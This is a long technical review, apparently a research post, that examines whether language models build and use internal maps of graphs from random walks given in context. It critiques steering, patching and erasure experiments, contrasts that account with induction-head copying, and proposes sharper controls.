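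The ring of ten words with neighbour mixing shows that an edit can have a large effect even if nothing in the model reads positions. Suppose the original word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. After mixing, a word's vector has a dot product of 1.5 with itself and 0 with the vector for the opposite word. If we then replace its values on the two circular patterns with those of the opposite word, its dot product is 0.19 with the original word's vector and 1.31 with the opposite word's. A copier that looks up the best match by dot product would therefore retrieve the opposite word's successors.

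For a target two steps away, the edited vector still matches the original word better than the target (1.05 versus 0.70). A copier of this kind would therefore follow the edit for distant targets and often ignore it for near ones, whereas a model that used only the two coordinates should follow it equally well at any distance. Park and colleagues report averages over all targets, but their results could be broken down by distance, after allowing for the neighbours that nearby nodes share.

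Another result from jackransome shows that the map is closely tied to particular words. He compared the planes that held the map in different runs, using chordal distance, which is 0 for identical planes and 1.41 for perpendicular ones. Walks over the same layout gave very similar planes. When he kept the words but shuffled their places, the planes were barely aligned. He had not expected this, and he attributes it to neighbour mixing. In the mixing model, each axis of the map is a weighted sum of the word vectors, and a word's weight is its own coordinate on that axis, so shuffling the words changes the weights and turns the axis. For two random layouts of 16 words, this gives a chordal distance of about 1.32, which fits his description. If Llama used one fixed set of grid coordinates for any words, the planes should have matched across layouts.

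### The control that is missing

A random subspace is a poor comparison for directions chosen in this way. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.07 per cent of a vector's squared length, so removing them hardly changes the vector. The control in jackransome's experiment shows that deleting three dimensions doesn't always hurt prediction, but any deletion that blurs the differences between the words might hurt it as much as deleting the chosen directions did.

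Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, use a stricter control on a different task, in which Qwen3 models name the word two steps to the right. They train a probe to tell neighbours from non-neighbours, erase the directions it relies on, then retrain it and erase again, because later layers can repair a single deletion. As a control, they erase the same number of random directions and match the size of the change to each word's vector. Matsutani and colleagues point out that this does not control for interventions on other representations that matter to the task, and word identity is one of those. Neighbour mixing brings neighbours closer along almost any direction in which the words differ, so the probe may not have isolated position.

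The missing control would remove or swap directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't arrange them like the graph. The map takes up only two or three of the 15 directions in which the class means can vary. Along many of the others, neighbouring words are no more alike than distant ones. An experimenter could pick enough of these to match the variance of the map's components and give "apple" the values that "phone" has along them. If the predictions move to "code" and "mango" about as often as before, the original result reflects word identity. If they stay with "bird" and "house", the original result depends on how the map arranges the words.

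Two easier checks would also help. The experimenter could look at where the induction heads attend after the edit. A shift to the words that followed "phone" would be direct evidence of copying. The experimenter could also ask the model to repeat the last word. An answer of "phone" would mean the edit had changed the word as well as its place.

### Steering along a surface

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make the strongest newer case that models use the geometry. On a 5×5 grid and a 9×9 cylinder, they average the activations for each node and fit a smooth curved surface through the averages. They then replace the model's activation with a series of points on a path from one node to another. When the path follows the surface, the predictions pass smoothly through the nodes in between, and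 moving vertically barely changes the horizontal position, or vice versa. When the path is a straight line through activation space, the predictions jump from the start node to the end node. Wurgaft et al. call this jump "teleportation".

This shows more than moving the activation to a single new place, because the whole sequence of predictions follows the graph. But word identity could still explain the predictions, since each average belongs to one word. On the 4×4 grid, a path along such a surface from "apple" to "egg" would pass through or close to the averages for "bird" and "car". Near each average, the model would receive roughly the activation it normally has for that word, so we'd expect it to predict that word's neighbours whether or not it uses distances on the surface.

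Teleportation doesn't require a map either, because the activation halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors is an equal blend of the two words and contains nothing of the words between them on the graph. A useful control would be to shuffle the averages among the nodes, fit a new surface, and steer along that. If the predictions pass through the words in the shuffled order about as smoothly, the order comes from the path that the experimenters chose. Wurgaft and colleagues also find an impressive correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation surface and distances along a matching surface fitted to the model's outputs. But a model that derived both its activations and its outputs from the same transitions could show the same correlation without using the geometry to predict.

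Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the word fixed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues transfer activations between prompts that end on the same word but come from different graphs. However, this tests for information about the graph as a whole rather than a word's place on the map.

### What "causally relevant" means here

The interventions are good evidence that Llama uses the directions holding the map when it continues a random walk. Deleting them lowers accuracy, and moving a word along them shifts the predictions towards the target's neighbours, which is more specific than general damage. The geometry is therefore probably not a by-product, if that means nothing downstream depends on these directions. This is compatible with the statistical account, because an induction circuit needs information about the current word, and some of that information may lie in the same directions.

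The results also apply only to next-word prediction. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports that models often can't use such representations flexibly.

The semantic account requires the distances to matter, so that having "apple" near "bird" helps the model predict the next word. No experiment so far has changed the distances while leaving the words equally easy to tell apart. One could do this by exchanging map coordinates consistently throughout the prompt, giving every "apple" the coordinates of "phone", every "phone" those of "milk", and so on. Each word would still have its own recognisable vector, so a copying mechanism could still match it with its earlier occurrences, at least if the edit came before the induction heads. Only the map's agreement with the graph would be lost. If accuracy fell much more than after a similar exchange along directions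 that don't hold the map, that would be much better evidence that the model uses the geometry.

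## Does the model infer structure beyond the transitions it has seen?

Suppose a long walk on the 4×4 grid has visited every word many times but has never stepped between "apple" and "house", which are neighbors. A model that has inferred the layout would still predict "house" as a possible next word after "apple", while a model that only recalls earlier pairs would have no basis for predicting it. Ordinary walks can't distinguish the two models because both do well on them.

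### What copying predicts for a missing pair

If "apple" has appeared 20 times and "bird" followed every time, a copier that simply counts gives "bird" a probability of 1 and every other word 0. Induction heads need not be this strict. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer induction circuit can also smooth its estimates, and they find this smoothing in transformers trained on random sequences. For a circuit that matches only the current word, their formula gives a possible next word $m$ the probability

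$$p(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + e^{\beta}N_{\text{match}}(m)+N_{\text{other}}(m)}{e^{\kappa}+e^{\beta}N_{\text{match}}+N_{\text{other}}} .$$

$N_{\text{match}}(m)$ is the number of times $m$ followed the current word, $N_{\text{other}}(m)$ is the number of times it followed any other word, and the same symbols without $m$ are the totals. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strictly the head matches. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches plain counting, and at lower values the circuit relies partly on how common each word is. The parameter $\kappa$ is the head's attention score for a marker at the start of the prompt, which in effect adds the same small count to every word.

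If that addition equals half a sighting per word and the matching is strict, "bird" gets a probability of 20.5/28, or 73 per cent, and each of the other 15 words gets 1.8 per cent. "House" now has some probability, but no more than "phone". An unseen neighbour's probability is therefore evidence of inference only if it is higher than that of equally common words that are not neighbours.

Even that comparison can mislead on a square grid, because the walk alternates between two sets of words, like the colours of a chessboard. D'Angelo and colleagues' circuits can match the word before last while ignoring the current one. After "bird apple", such a circuit would predict words that earlier came two steps after "bird". These include "house", since the walk can go "bird milk house", but also "sand", "plane" and "egg". "House" would score higher than the average non-neighbour even though the circuit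 has no information about its link to "apple". A fair comparison matches words on chessboard colour as well as frequency.

Long contexts cause a different problem, because the pair's absence becomes evidence that the two words aren't connected. "Milk" and "plane" each have four neighbours on the full grid, and three if there is no edge between them. Each step from either word to one of its other neighbours is therefore 4/3 times as likely without the edge as with it. About 24 such steps multiply the odds against the edge by 1,000, and a walk includes that many in under 200 steps. A model that gave "plane" no extra probability after 1,400 words might therefore be inferring the structure correctly.

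### Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

Kowalyshyn and colleagues frame the question as one about belief, following a line of work that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat the prompt as evidence about a hidden concept that generated it. The model's prediction averages over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

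$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}) .$$

As examples accumulate, the weight moves to the concept that fits them. The proofs assume that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training text. Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design without attention heads, on synthetic text of this kind, and both learned in context.

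In this theory a concept is a set of transition probabilities between hidden states, so inferring a concept is a way of learning statistics. Bayesian inference can also be compatible with induction circuits. The estimate that gave "house" 1.8 per cent is exactly what a Bayesian should predict if each word's successors were determined independently of every other word's, and D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained transformers match this optimal prediction. A Bayesian who expected a grid would give "house" a much higher probability. The two differ only in their prior, the assumptions they start from, and we can't tell which prior produced a learning curve just because it looks Bayesian.

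Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, supplied the curve that Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions answered in character, for example as a narcissist would answer, and measured how likely it was to answer the next one in the same way. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. Here the vector was the average activation on prompts for one concept minus the average on prompts for a contrasting one. With $N$ examples and a steering strength of $m$, they model the log-odds that the model stays in character as

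$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} .$$

The examples count as evidence, with diminishing returns set by $\alpha$, while steering shifts the prior. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. This account fits behaviour closely, but Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the network carries out the updating. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite the work as evidence that Bayesian updating and induction circuits both contribute. But the "dual nature" in the title of the Bigelow paper refers to prompting and steering, and the paper's main experiments do not test induction circuits.

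### A penalty for complex graphs

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, a preprint from May 2026, Kowalyshyn and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B prompts that mix walks on a 4×4 grid with walks on a 16-word ring. Each 100-token segment comes from the ring with probability $\rho$ and from the grid otherwise. For graph $k$, they fit accuracy with

$$\hat p_k = p_{0,k}+(q_k-p_{0,k})\,\sigma\!\left(b_k+\gamma_k(\rho_k N)^{1-\alpha_k}\right),\qquad b_k=b_0-\lambda\,C(G_k) .$$

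Accuracy rises from $p_{0,k}$ to $q_k$ along the S-shaped curve $\sigma$, and $\rho_k N$ is the amount of text from graph $k$. The intercept $b_k$ represents the model's initial bias against graph $k$ and depends on the graph's complexity $C$, which is 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted penalty $\lambda$, which they interpret as a bias against complex structures, is positive whether or not the graphs share their words.

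The fit can't support that reading. With two graphs there are two intercepts, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\lambda=\frac{b_{\text{ring}}-b_{\text{grid}}}{32} .$$

So $\lambda$ is just the gap between the intercepts in different units, and it will be positive if anything makes the ring easier to start learning. The complexity measure also doesn't depend on how the edges are arranged. With 16 words, it is four bits per edge, so a random graph with 24 edges has the same 96 bits as the grid.

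Copying alone makes the ring easier than the grid. Each ring transition recurs more often, and an induction head also has to divide its attention among the successors it finds, which hurts words with more successors. Suppose the head can raise the successors' scores (logits) by $B$ in total, split evenly, and the competing words together weigh as much as 100 words with no boost. The two successors of a ring word reach a combined probability of 50 per cent when $2e^{B/2}=100$, at $B\approx7.8$. A grid word with three neighbours needs $3e^{B/3}=100$, or $B\approx10.5$. If $B$ grows with context, a model that only copies reaches 50 per cent with less context on the ring.

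Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report that the grid's turning point moves later as the share of ring text increases, and argue that induction heads can't explain this. But a prompt that is half ring text contains only half as much grid text, so a copier would need a prompt about twice as long to see as many grid transitions. The $\rho_k N$ in their formula expresses the same dilution. They acknowledge that the fitted $b_0$ hit their limit of −15 in the shared-word condition, which they think may have made $\lambda$ too small. The estimate of $\lambda$ is unreliable in any case.

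### Two graphs in one set of vectors

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would blend the two graphs instead of keeping them in orthogonal subspaces. Their argument relies on prompts in which the grid and the ring share their words in equal proportions.

PCA always returns perpendicular components, so finding one graph in some components and the other graph in the rest doesn't show how the model separates the two. The published figures overlay the edges of both graphs on the same plots, and the paper lists measuring the angles between subspaces as a next step.

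Blending neighbours from the two graphs would also keep both maps. Suppose neighbour mixing takes the average of a word's grid neighbours and the average of its ring neighbours, and adds an equal blend of the two to the word's vector. If the two layouts are unrelated, this roughly doubles the variance along the smoothest patterns of each graph, but raises the variance along the average pattern by only about 6 per cent. The leading components then contain a map of the grid and a map of the ring in nearly perpendicular directions, even though the mixing does not distinguish between the two graphs.

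Copying can keep the graphs separate. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, so "c" might lead to "a" in one chunk and "b" in another. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk, while heads in earlier layers attended to any successor. Deleting all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance performance.

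They also deleted one head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to successors, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the right context. If Llama has similar heads, they could recall grid transitions during a grid segment and ring transitions during a ring segment, and the model would appear to hold two separate beliefs.

The only numerical measure of the geometry is the Dirichlet energy, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues normalise so that lower values mean closer agreement with the graph. It rises from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens. This change is smaller than the stated uncertainty, so the safest reading is that agreement with the graph did not improve. On a 16-word ring, unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07 and a perfect circle 0.08. Adding 30 per cent of the neighbours' average to perpendicular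 word vectors would give 0.79. A modest amount of neighbour mixing would therefore produce values like those reported, and neither the main text nor the appendices include a control for it.

### Patching activations between prompts

Activation patching tests whether information at one point in the network affects the output. Kowalyshyn and colleagues run the model on a grid walk, the "clean" prompt, and save its vector at the last position after some layer. They then run it on a ring walk that ends on the same word, the "corrupt" prompt, and replace the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. The score is the average logit of the word's grid neighbours minus the average logit of its ring neighbours, rescaled so that 0 means no change from the ring prompt and 1 means the model behaves as it does on the grid prompt.

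| Layer patched | Share of the grid preference transferred | Contrast for "held-out" neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

These are averages over 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. The near-complete transfer at layer 30 was almost guaranteed, because only one layer follows it. After the last layer, the next-word prediction depends only on the vector at the last position, so patching that vector would score exactly 1 whatever the mechanism.

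The last column concerns unseen transitions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues separate the current word's grid neighbours into those whose edge appeared in the prompt and those whose edge did not. By layer 30 the patch also favours the second group, and they stress that the corrupt prompt never contained these edges. However, the vector comes from the clean prompt, which their appendix confirms they did not check. In a grid walk of 1,400 words, each transition occurs about 29 times on average, so a pair-copier would have learned the "held-out" neighbours from the clean prompt in the ordinary way, and the patch would carry its prediction across.

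Copying also explains why this effect appears late. After a patch at layer 16, induction heads in the remaining layers still read the ring prompt and copy ring successors. A real test would keep the edge out of both prompts. Patching would then be unnecessary, because the model's prediction on the clean prompt would show whether it had inferred the edge.

### Steering from ring to grid

To steer the model, Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the average last-position vector over 1,000 grid contexts, subtract the average over 1,000 ring contexts, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations in new ring contexts. Adding five times the vector recovers 0.449 of the gap between ring and grid behaviour, averaged over layers 20 to 28. Random vectors of the same length recover 0.019, and vectors computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels recover −0.006. Subtracting the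 vector pushes the predictions the other way, to −0.192.

The controls show that this direction has a specific effect, but the vector may only weaken the prediction of ring neighbours, without creating an expectation of grid neighbours. The score of 0.449 is a difference, so it rises if the prediction of grid neighbours strengthens or that of ring neighbours weakens. If the model prefers grid neighbours on the grid as much as it prefers ring neighbours on the ring, an edit that only removed the ring preference would score 0.5. The appendix also supports this interpretation, since it reports that the logits for held-out edges are hard to move with a single vector.

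The result also depends on how strongly the vector is added. Adding it once moves the average ring activation to the average grid activation, but this recovers only 0.087. Most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt must depend on the particular word or context, as the authors suggest. If the direction represented "this is a grid", a vector computed with one set of words should also work with another. jackransome found that the map's plane turns when the same words change places, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

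Kowalyshyn and colleagues may be right that the model infers structure in addition to copying transitions it has seen. But copying that keeps different contexts separate, combined with neighbour mixing, could explain most of their results.

### Hidden nodes with several words

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, by Hosseini, Li and colleagues, comes closer to testing unseen transitions. Its main geometric measure is how straight a path Gemma-2-27B's vectors trace from one token to the next. If $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$, the curvature there is the angle between the step $x_{k+1}-x_k$ and the step after it. Straightening is the average curvature at the first layer minus the average at a later layer. The hypothesis is that models straighten these paths to make the next token easier to extrapolate. In natural text, straightening peaks in layers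 15 to 25, and shuffling the tokens reduces it.

On a 6×6 grid of single words, the paths become straighter as the context grows. Average straightening correlates at 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbours, but this correlation is computed from averages at just five context lengths, and both quantities grow with context.

Straightening also doesn't show how the model predicts. If successive words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the angle between consecutive steps is 120 degrees. Adding the previous word's vector at each position reduces the angle to 90 degrees. Adding half of the next word's vector instead, as a model that predicted that word might, reduces it to about 100 degrees. Copying and inference would both straighten the path in this second way once they made the predictions accurate.

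The new five-word test walks on this grid still consist of word pairs the model has already seen. In 1,000 words, each of the 120 possible transitions occurs about eight times on average. If the exact test walk had appeared once before, a model that only copies pairs would have seen each of its pairs about nine times instead of eight. This would explain why an earlier appearance made almost no difference (0.1 standard deviations).

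In the second task, the graph is a 4×4 grid of 16 hidden nodes, each with four related words, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moves between hidden nodes, and at each step the model sees one of the current node's words, picked at random. In the zero-shot condition, Hosseini and colleagues kept certain word-to-word transitions out of the context and then used them in the test walk. For example, the context might never contain "rain dog", even though other weather words precede "dog" and "rain" precedes other animals.

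On the withheld transitions, the model's preference for valid neighbours was 2.2 standard deviations stronger with a long context than with a short one. Comparing against short contexts controls for associations the words had before the walk began. In long contexts, the preference was still 0.78 standard deviations weaker on withheld transitions than on ordinary ones. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model learns the hidden graph and does not just memorise pairs of tokens.

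This is the best evidence so far of prediction beyond the observed pairs, but the scoring weakens it. The score compares the combined logits of all valid next words with those of all invalid ones. A word whose node has three neighbours has 12 valid successors. If one transition is withheld, the other 11 can still occur in the context, and a model that only copied observed pairs would score well on those alone. The paper gives no separate figure for the withheld word, which is what we need to tell whether the model predicts unseen transitions.

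Even if the withheld word did gain probability, looser copying could explain it. At "rain", an induction head that matches similar words could attend to what followed "snow" and copy "dog". Or a head could attend to "horse", which had followed "rain", and promote animals in general. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe heads that copy whole words by meaning and work alongside those that copy exact tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Heads that copy by meaning would extend a transition from one animal to another without any map of the 16 nodes.

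Giving each node four unrelated words would remove this help from pretraining. The model would have to learn from the walk that the four words belong together. Neighbour mixing would help, since words at the same node have the same neighbours and would end up with similar vectors. If an induction head then matched words by that similarity, copying would itself use the geometry. On the plain grid, matching by similarity would produce wrong predictions, because the words closest to "apple" are "bird" and "house", and nothing that follows them can follow "apple".

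The zero-shot condition also gives the model ample evidence of the hidden edges. A walk of 2,048 words crosses each edge about 85 times, whereas a particular word-to-word transition appears fewer than three times on average. The model therefore had to extend a frequently seen link to new words, which is easier than inferring an unseen link from the layout. Withholding all 16 word pairs between two neighbouring nodes, in both directions, would test the harder inference.

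Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use several strategies for in-context learning, depending on how the context is organised. In few-shot tasks, such as giving a country's capital after eight examples, the path straightened over the fixed wording between question and answer but not over the answer itself. They made no causal interventions, so their results show only that straightening correlates with good prediction.

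### The first visit to a word

A cleaner test uses the plain grid, with no edge missing. Suppose the walk has covered every word except "phone" and now steps there from "code". A model that only copies pairs it has seen has nothing to copy, because no word has ever followed "phone". A looser copier might predict a return to "code", since walks often turn back. Only a model that had worked out where the other 15 words sit on the grid could infer that "phone" fills the empty corner and that "mango" must be its other neighbour. "Bird" and "house" would be good comparison words, because they have the same number of neighbours as "mango" and the same chessboard colour.

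Every complete walk contains such a moment, so researchers could look for the effect in existing runs. On a 16-word grid, however, that moment usually comes within the first hundred or so words, when Llama may not yet have learned the rest of the grid. An experimenter could keep the walk away from "phone" for 1,000 words and then let the walk reach it. Once the walk had stepped from "code" to "phone", the long absence would no longer count much against a link between "mango" and "phone", because the walk had gone just as long without using the link between "code" and "phone".

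## Can the model use the learned structure for another task?

In all the tests so far, the model has predicted the next word of a walk. Someone who knew where the words lie on a grid could also name the word two rows below "milk". *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports that open-weights models mostly fail at tasks like this, even when their vectors match the graph. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert", meaning that they mostly don't affect the model's responses outside the walk.

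The main experiments test the three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B on the grids and lines on which Lepori and colleagues had reproduced the graph tracing results.

### Distance correlation

To test whether a model can use a map, the experimenter first needs prompts that produce a good one. Lepori and colleagues chose the prompt length for each model and graph by distance correlation:

$$D_C=\operatorname{corr}\left(\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert_2,\ \lVert G_i-G_j\rVert_1\right).$$

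Here $G_i$ is the position of word $i$ on the graph, so the second term is the number of steps between the two words. Distance correlation can detect errors that Dirichlet energy misses. Suppose a line of 16 words bends round until its ends almost meet. Neighbours are still close together, so the energy, as a fraction of the sum over all pairs, is only 0.009, compared with 0.003 for the straight line and about 0.125 for unrelated vectors. But the distance correlation drops from 1 to 0.57, because words 15 steps apart are now side by side.

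A high value isn't evidence for one account of where the map comes from over the other. On the 4×4 grid, a perfectly flat square scores 0.96 rather than 1 because the formula compares straight-line distances with steps along the edges. Arditi's toy model of neighbour mixing scores 0.82 after one round.

The prompt lengths that gave the best average correlation in the last and third-to-last layers ranged from 100 to 1,600. For OLMo on the 16-word line, the best length was 150 in one prompt format and 1,400 in the other.

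### Delaying the answer

In the first experiment, the task is still to predict a valid next word, but the walk appears in one of two places. In the "prefilled" condition, the walk starts the model's own reply, and the model continues it. In the "instruction" condition, the walk is in the user's message and the model has to give the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the prediction.

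Across 1,000 assignments of words to places, the models reliably predicted a valid word in the prefilled condition but performed poorly in the instruction condition. The vectors matched the graph at least as well in the instruction condition, and extending the prompts to a length of 1,500 didn't help. Lepori and colleagues infer that the models had encoded the structure but could not use it after a delay.

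The delay also interferes with copying, though. In the prefilled condition, the last token is "apple", and an induction head at that position attends to whatever followed "apple" earlier. In the instruction condition, the last token is a marker that opens the model's turn, so an induction head there would attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of that marker, which is unrelated to the walk. For copying to work, another head must first bring "apple" forward to the marker's position. A model that predicted from a map would need the same step, because its prediction also depends on the word where the walk ended. Both accounts can therefore explain the drop in accuracy.

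To help locate the problem, the experimenter could leave the walk in the user's message and start the model's reply with "apple", the last word of the walk. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the model had retained the transitions and had failed only to track its position in the walk. The experimenter could also ask for the last word, since a model can't be expected to name the neighbours of "apple" if it can't repeat the word.

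Lepori and colleagues took the idea of a delay from Hu and Frank (2024), who found that language models predict words in natural sentences less well when the prediction is delayed. That paper's title, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suggests a more cautious reading, that the extra demand hides an ability the model has.

### Applying a rule to a new word

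The second experiment, which the paper calls adaptive world modelling, changes the task itself. The prompt contains a walk and then some examples of a rule that maps words in one position to words in another. On the 16-word grid used throughout this report, the examples for "two steps down" could be:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| apple | car |
| rock | code |
| bird | egg |
| sand | mango |
| box | sun |
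| math | phone |

The model then sees "milk" and should answer "opera", a word that never directly follows "milk" in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues tested one-step and two-step rules on every graph. On the 5×5 grid they added a rule that moves two places in one direction and one in the other. Most prompts had ten examples, but those for the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid had six, because only eight such pairs exist. Accuracy was about 40 per cent on the 4×4 grid for both rules, and generally poor elsewhere.

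For one-step rules, a model can do fairly well by naming any word that appeared next to the input in the walk. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a word below them. The first has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so a random guess between neighbours is right with probability (1 + 14 × ½)/15, or 53.3 per cent. The same strategy gives 52.1 per cent on the longer line, 33.3 per cent on the 4×4 grid and 31.2 per cent on the 5×5 grid. The models' 40 per cent on the 4×4 grid is therefore only slightly better than guessing a neighbour.

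The two-step result has a similar weakness. In the example above, the six pairs and the word "milk" use up 13 of the 16 words. Only "opera", "house" and "plane" remain, so a model that avoids words it has already seen in the examples scores 33 per cent by guessing. It could do much better by also using the chessboard pattern of the walk. A two-step rule always leads to a word of the same colour. "House" and "plane" are neighbours of "milk" and so have the other colour, which leaves only "opera". Averaged over all the possible cases, elimination and colour together would give 71 per cent. The open-weights models score far below that, so they fail to use even fairly simple statistics of the prompt.

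### Did the models fail to find the rule?

A model could represent the layout well and still fail because it couldn't infer the rule from the examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk on the grids with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4×4 grid for both rules. So these models can often infer the rule when the prompt states the layout.

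This rules out one explanation, but writing out the coordinates also changes the kind of task. If "milk" is at "1 1", the model can change the first number to 3 and look up the item listed at "3 1". Digits and lookups like this are common in training text. A position spread over thousands of activations has no standard format, and a model may be unable to do the same calculation on it even if later layers can read the position.

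The paper also compares the vectors of the same words in the walk and in the rule examples. If the model used the map to work out the rule, the vectors in the examples should show the same geometry. Their relative Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples than in the walk, so the graph was less visible in the examples. Lepori and colleagues take this as further evidence that the model does not carry the map over to the new task.

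Neighbour mixing also predicts that the grid geometry will weaken. In the examples for a two-step rule, "milk" no longer follows one of its grid neighbours, so previous-token heads stop contributing to the grid. The weaker geometry may show only that the grid depended on adjacent words in the context.

Two further attempts to help the models also failed. Gemma-3-27B did no better with walks of 1,500 words. On the 5×5 grid, accuracy was still poor when the prompt presented the complete task three times before the final question, each time with a 500-word walk and three examples. All three presentations used the same layout and the same words.

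### Models that reason in writing

The third experiment used four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of them did much better than the open-weights models on lines, for both one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids. All except Gemini 2.5 Flash still predicted the next word well, especially on grids, so the difficulty was in applying the rule.

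The two Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could follow the rule. Lepori and colleagues also gave them 1,000 walks and asked them to describe the underlying structure. The descriptions were graded using a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models did well on this test, but not perfectly. Telling them the size of the grid, and that the examples map positions to positions, improved their performance on the rules, but they still didn't solve the task.

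The gap between lines and grids may exist because a line is easier to rebuild in writing. A model can join pairs from a line end to end, so "apple bird" and "bird car" give "apple bird car". A grid requires a layout in two dimensions, with several constraints on each word.

Success through written reasoning would be weak evidence about the hidden geometry. A model could list the neighbours of "milk", then the neighbours of those words, and find that "opera" is two steps away and that only one word links the two. "Math" has the same property in the other direction, but the examples show which direction is wanted. The model can copy the transitions for each step from the prompt, so the written reasoning would contain the layout however the vectors were arranged.

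Lepori and colleagues tried removing reasoning from the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could only limit to 128 tokens, often got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash with no reasoning sometimes got much better, particularly at next-word prediction on lines. They speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations, which had already adapted to the graph. Reasoning may also have led Flash to reject correct answers that it could have found by simple copying.

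### Demonstrations from other worlds

These four models date from 2025. In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues published a follow-up on newer models, which found that including the right kind of demonstrations in the prompt helps a lot. Each demonstration contains a walk, some examples of the two-step rule, a question and its answer. Unlike the repeated presentations that had failed earlier, each demonstration assigns the words to different places, so the model can learn from it only what kind of task it faces, not the answer to the final question.

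With up to 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose in all nine models tested. Better understanding of the format would explain some of this, but the three Qwen3 models improved even when the demonstrations used a differently shaped graph from the question. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations, even with its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to 16 tokens. So the earlier failures do not reflect a fixed limit on what language models can do with a walk in a single pass.

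Much of the improvement came from elimination. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about the graph, the Qwen3 models scored nearly as well as before, but the closed models' scores fell much more. For two 16-word graphs, the researchers also examined only the answers that were among the three words left after elimination. More of these were correct than the one third expected from guessing, and the share rose substantially in the larger models.

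The closed models therefore used the order of the walk, but shuffling removes the chessboard pattern as well as the map. On the square grid, elimination and colour already give 71 per cent, so even a score of 80 per cent would leave little for a map to explain. The second graph, a grid of triangles, is a better test because its words can't be divided into two alternating colours. Performance above one third there must come from something else in the walk, such as which words tend to appear near each other.

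Matsutani and colleagues also tested whether the models' vectors changed. The vectors in the final walk matched its graph about equally well however many demonstrations came first, so better maps can't explain the better answers. For the words in the rule examples, the vectors' energy did fall as demonstrations were added. Each of these words follows "Input:" or "Output:", so a previous-token head has no graph neighbour to copy there, and other heads must be bringing in information from the walk. Those heads could be using the learned map, but an induction head at "milk" would also copy information from the words that followed "milk" earlier, and adding that to its vector would lower the energy.

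### Low accuracy and causal use

Accuracy alone can't establish that a representation is inert, because that is a causal claim. A model might use its map and still get the wrong answer, for example by moving in the wrong direction. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, but Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encode which words are neighbours, using random erasures as the control. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer for Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid.

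| Demonstrations | Graph directions erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the graph did less damage than erasing random directions. The same was true in 14 of the 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five graphs. This supports calling the map inert more directly than the low accuracy does, but the erasure was incomplete. After 20 rounds of erasure on the 4×4 grid, a new probe of layer 20 in Qwen3-4B could still tell neighbours from other pairs with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.78 before erasure and 0.50 for guessing.

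With 16 demonstrations, erasing the graph did more damage than the random erasure in 9 of the 15 combinations. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations increase the use of the map, and the change in the gap between the two kinds of erasure was statistically significant in 12 combinations. But most of that change came from the random erasure, which did less damage in all 15 combinations, while the damage from erasing the graph rose in eight and fell in seven. The demonstrations may have made the models less sensitive to erasure in general while their reliance on these directions stayed much the same. The models would still be relying on them to some extent, and the researchers describe the use as partial.

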